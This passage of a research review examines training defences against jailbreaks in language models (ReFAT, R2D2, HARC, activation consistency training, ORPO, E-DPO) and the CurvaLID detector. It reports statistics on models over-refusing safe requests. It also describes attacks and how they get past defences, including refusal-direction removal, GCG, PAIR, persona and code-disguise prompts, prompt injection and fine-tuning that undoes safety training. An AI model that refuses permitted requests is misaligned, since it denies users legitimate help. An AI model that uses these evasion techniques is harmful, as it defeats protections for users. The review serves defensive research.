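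ReFAT trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and in some training passes it subtracts the refusal direction at every layer. Because training changes the activations, Yu and colleagues recalculated the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also trained the models on ordinary conversations to keep them useful. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same data without subtracting the direction.

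The next table gives the success rates of three attacks. GCG is the text search that Teo and colleagues also used, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works. The third attack removes the refusal direction from the activations. The last column is the share of safe but risky-sounding requests from the XSTest benchmark that the model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Safe requests answered |
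|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| | Same data, no removal | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| | Same data, no removal | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
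| | Same data, no removal | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| | ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

The comparison with ordinary refusal training is the most useful part because the two groups differ only in whether training removed the direction. That difference accounts for most of the protection. It also changed scores on the MMLU knowledge test by less than one point in all three models.

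GCG and PAIR search for new prompts against each model, so they partly adapted to the trained models. None of the attacks used knowledge of how ReFAT works, for example by also removing a second direction. Some GCG prompts still succeeded against Llama by getting it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from standard English instructions and suggest using more varied ones.

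They also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations. To test this, they compared the direction with 99 random vectors for each prompt. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters, so ranking above 99 of them is weak evidence that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst case.

ReFAT makes refusal less dependent on its main direction, but the attack results don't show what replaces that direction. The model might use other straight directions, recognise harm in a different layer, or develop a curved encoding. Any of these could explain why removing the original direction no longer works.

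### Training against attacks that keep changing

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) trains on real attacks instead of imitating their effect. It keeps a pool of adversarial prompts, uses GCG to update some of them as the model changes, and trains the model to refuse them. Yu and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes about 1,700 times as much computation as ReFAT.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed Mistral 7B through 500 steps of R2D2. They tested it with a fixed set of GCG prompts, then generated new attacks against three of the checkpoints with GCG and with AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. They also asked people to rate the model's answers to 60 harmless prompts:

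| | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, fixed GCG prompts | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Attack success, new GCG prompts | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Attack success, new AutoDAN prompts | 0% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Harmless prompts answered at least partly helpfully | 0% | 63.3% | 86.7% |

The perfect score at step 50 is not evidence that the model could resist attack, because it didn't answer any of the harmless prompts helpfully either. As it became useful again, it also became easier to attack. At step 250, the model looked nearly secure when tested with the fixed prompts, but attacks generated for that checkpoint succeeded almost 12 times as often.

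Lan and colleagues searched each checkpoint for the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's output on safe prompts. The best direction was in layer 23 or 24 until step 100, but it was in the first layer by step 250. Ordinary fine-tuning without adversarial prompts also moved it to an early layer by step 50. The fixed attacks still succeeded against that model more than half the time, so moving the direction is not enough to make a model robust.

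The effective rank, another measure of how many directions matter, stayed near 1.24 throughout. Lan and colleagues calculated it from differences between the averages for harmful and safe prompts, not from individual prompts, so it can't be compared directly with the stable rank in the OLMo experiments. The amount of rotation doesn't explain the robustness either. At step 500, the largest angle between the original and current subspaces was 43 degrees under R2D2 and 53 degrees under ordinary fine-tuning, which produced the less robust model.

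At step 500, late in training, removing three of the best-placed directions from the selected layer reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25% to zero. This was surprising because Arditi and colleagues had made models comply by removing a direction. But the removal also made the model refuse 96.8% of safe requests and reduced the share of at least partly helpful answers from 86.7% to 38.3%. The directions that affect refusal in this model also affect its usefulness, so editing them doesn't separate harmful requests from safe ones.

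R2D2 therefore changed where the most usable refusal direction lies without increasing the number of directions. Lan and colleagues studied one model with one training run of each kind and did not measure curvature.

### Lining up harm and refusal

A model can recognise harm without refusing, as Wu and colleagues found in Llama. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried to close this gap by training the two signals to occur together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and moved apart in the late layers. Different jailbreaks exploited the separation in different ways:

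- Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona left the harmfulness signal in place but weakened refusal.
- PAIR weakened the harmfulness signal instead.
- CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, weakened both.

Let $h$ be the activation at the end of the user's request and $h'$ the activation just before the reply. For a harmful prompt, HARC adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\;m-\cos(h,v_{\text{harm}})\big)+\max\big(0,\;m-\cos(h',v_{\text{refuse}})\big),$$

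which is zero only if both cosines reach the target $m$. For a harmless prompt, it penalises either cosine for being positive. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the harmfulness signal often reappears once the model has begun to write harmful text. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

HARC training aligned the harmfulness and refusal directions much more closely in the targeted layers. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 15.7% and 25.7%, but made both models refuse far more safe requests. On XSTest, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of safe requests that Llama refused from 10.9% to 23.9%, while HARC lowered it to 3.5%. HARC left average scores on five tests of ability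 almost unchanged, at 67.0% for Llama and 71.7% for Qwen.

CodeAttack still succeeded 29.0% of the time against Llama and 34.0% against Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' weak harmfulness signal, which gives the training little to strengthen. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

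The penalty is a sum of two separate terms, and training can reduce each on its own, so it doesn't make one signal depend on the other. The two signals may therefore appear together on prompts like those in the training data, while an unfamiliar attack produces one without the other. A direct test would push activations along the harmfulness direction and check whether refusal follows more reliably than before.

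Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who knew about the defence. Attackers who could retrain the model undid it with about 160 harmful examples. HARC brings directions together, whereas varied refusal openings spread refusal out. Bringing them together could help an attacker who edits activations, since removing one direction might then weaken both signals. The main tests cover only attackers who write prompts, so they do not rule this out.

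### Bringing rewritten requests back

Many jailbreaks reword requests that the model would refuse if asked plainly. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to treat the plain and reworded versions alike. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied ACT to five models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

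Each training example is a pair of prompts, one plain and one rewritten. Both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which the chat format adds between the user's text and the reply. ACT minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\ell,t}(\text{rewritten})-h^{0}_{\ell,t}(\text{plain})\big\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers, $t$ runs over the shared tokens, and $h^0$ is the activation of the original model. The method therefore reduces the distance that rewriting can move the activations just before the model starts to reason. It doesn't need example refusals, but it can only bring a jailbreak back to wherever the plain request leads. If the original model answers the plain request, ACT gives it no reason to refuse.

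Shah and colleagues ran the most thorough test of adaptive prompts among these studies. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, then gave it 40 attempts at each harmful request. For comparison, they also defended the models by training them to produce the plain request's output, reasoning included, when given the rewritten one:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Output training | ACT | MMLU, original | MMLU after ACT |
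|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

ACT was at least as robust as output training on every model, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for output training. The zeros may also overstate its robustness. The attacking model learns from partial successes, so it has little to learn from if the target refuses everything at first. A stronger attacker, or one that can see the weights, might find prompts that this one missed.

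ACT worked less well against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to take over the model. Shah and colleagues trained attackers for this task and allowed them eight attempts per example. The attackers succeeded in 37% of test cases against GPT-OSS-20B and in at least 96% against Gemma-4.

The defence was close to linear. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's, which gave one direction per layer. In Qwen3-8B, adding this direction to the original model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made it comply with most of them. At the strongest setting, adding the direction also made the original model refuse about 21% of harmless prompts. The effect was similarly clear in Qwen3-1.7B but only partial in the other three models.

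Qwen3-8B withstood every adaptive prompt attack in this test, even though one direction per layer could largely undo its defence. This weakens the idea that a model needs a curved or many-directional encoding to resist jailbreaks.

### Changing the training objective

The methods described so far act on activations or add attacks to the training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied how more standard kinds of safety training affect the geometry. They started from models without safety training and compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, a second method adds written reasoning that explains each safety decision, and ORPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each cell of the next table gives the success rate of 2,000 fixed jailbreak prompts, then the share of safe XSTest requests that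 the model refused.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Every model resisted the most jailbreaks when trained with ORPO. ORPO also caused less over-refusal than supervised training, but the models still over-refused far more than before training. The data may explain part of ORPO's lead, since it used 11,179 prompts with paired answers, while the other methods used 20,000 prompts, four fifths of them harmless.

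The three methods produced different refusal directions, though those from supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle layers under supervised training and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network when training included reasoning. This spreads the signal over more layers, but not necessarily over more directions within a layer. Because Nguyen and colleagues calculated each direction from two averages, their comparison can't show whether the geometry is curved.

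They conclude that none of the methods achieves three goals at once: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that is separate from general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They call this a trilemma, but their results cover only the methods and models they tested and don't prove that the goals conflict. Separating safety from general ability proved difficult in Llama. When they pushed its activations strongly towards refusal, its accuracy on a selection of MMLU questions fell from around 30% to between 0% and 4%, regardless of the training method.

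E-DPO, which Su and colleagues based on their theorem about jailbreaks, changes the objective too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of answers, also keeps the trained model close to a reference model. If training succeeds perfectly, the probability of a reply $e$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,e)/\beta\big),$$

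where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A harmful reply that the reference model is likely to give therefore starts with an advantage. E-DPO reduces this advantage by giving the reference model a safer version of any harmful prompt, for instance one with an added reminder to answer ethically.

Suppose the reference model gives harmful replies half of the time, and the reward divides the odds of a harmful reply by 20. The trained model then gives harmful replies 4.8% of the time. If the safer prompt lowers the reference model's rate to 10%, the same reward brings the trained model's rate down to about 0.6%.

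The measured benefit was much smaller. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, the average attack success rate was 36.95% with E-DPO and 42.00% with ordinary DPO. Su and colleagues report no loss of general performance on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. HarmBench's attacks weren't designed to defeat E-DPO, so the result doesn't show how well the method would withstand an attacker who knew about it. E-DPO changes the probabilities of replies and doesn't target the rank, alignment or curvature of any internal feature.

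### Curvature as a warning sign

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the curvature of image classifiers' loss by penalizing it directly. None of these methods for language models does the equivalent for the encoding of harmfulness or refusal. Even Teo and colleagues' random projection, which was meant to make safety less linear, also changed the network in other ways.

CurvaLID uses curvature to detect adversarial prompts rather than to train a safer model. It treats the embeddings of a prompt's words as a sequence of points and measures how sharply the path through them bends. It combines this measure with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension (LID). A string of unrelated words could plausibly trace a more irregular path than an ordinary sentence, which would make curvature useful for detecting some attacks.

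The bending of that path is unrelated to the shape of a safety feature. A model could encode harmfulness along a straight line or a tight curve, and in either case a prompt's path through embedding space could bend sharply or hardly at all. A good detection rate would therefore show that adversarial prompts differ from ordinary ones in their wording, not that curved features make a model easier or harder to attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for fluent prompts whose paths resemble those of normal text. Since the detector doesn't change the model, any prompt that got past it would be as likely to work as it would be without the detector.
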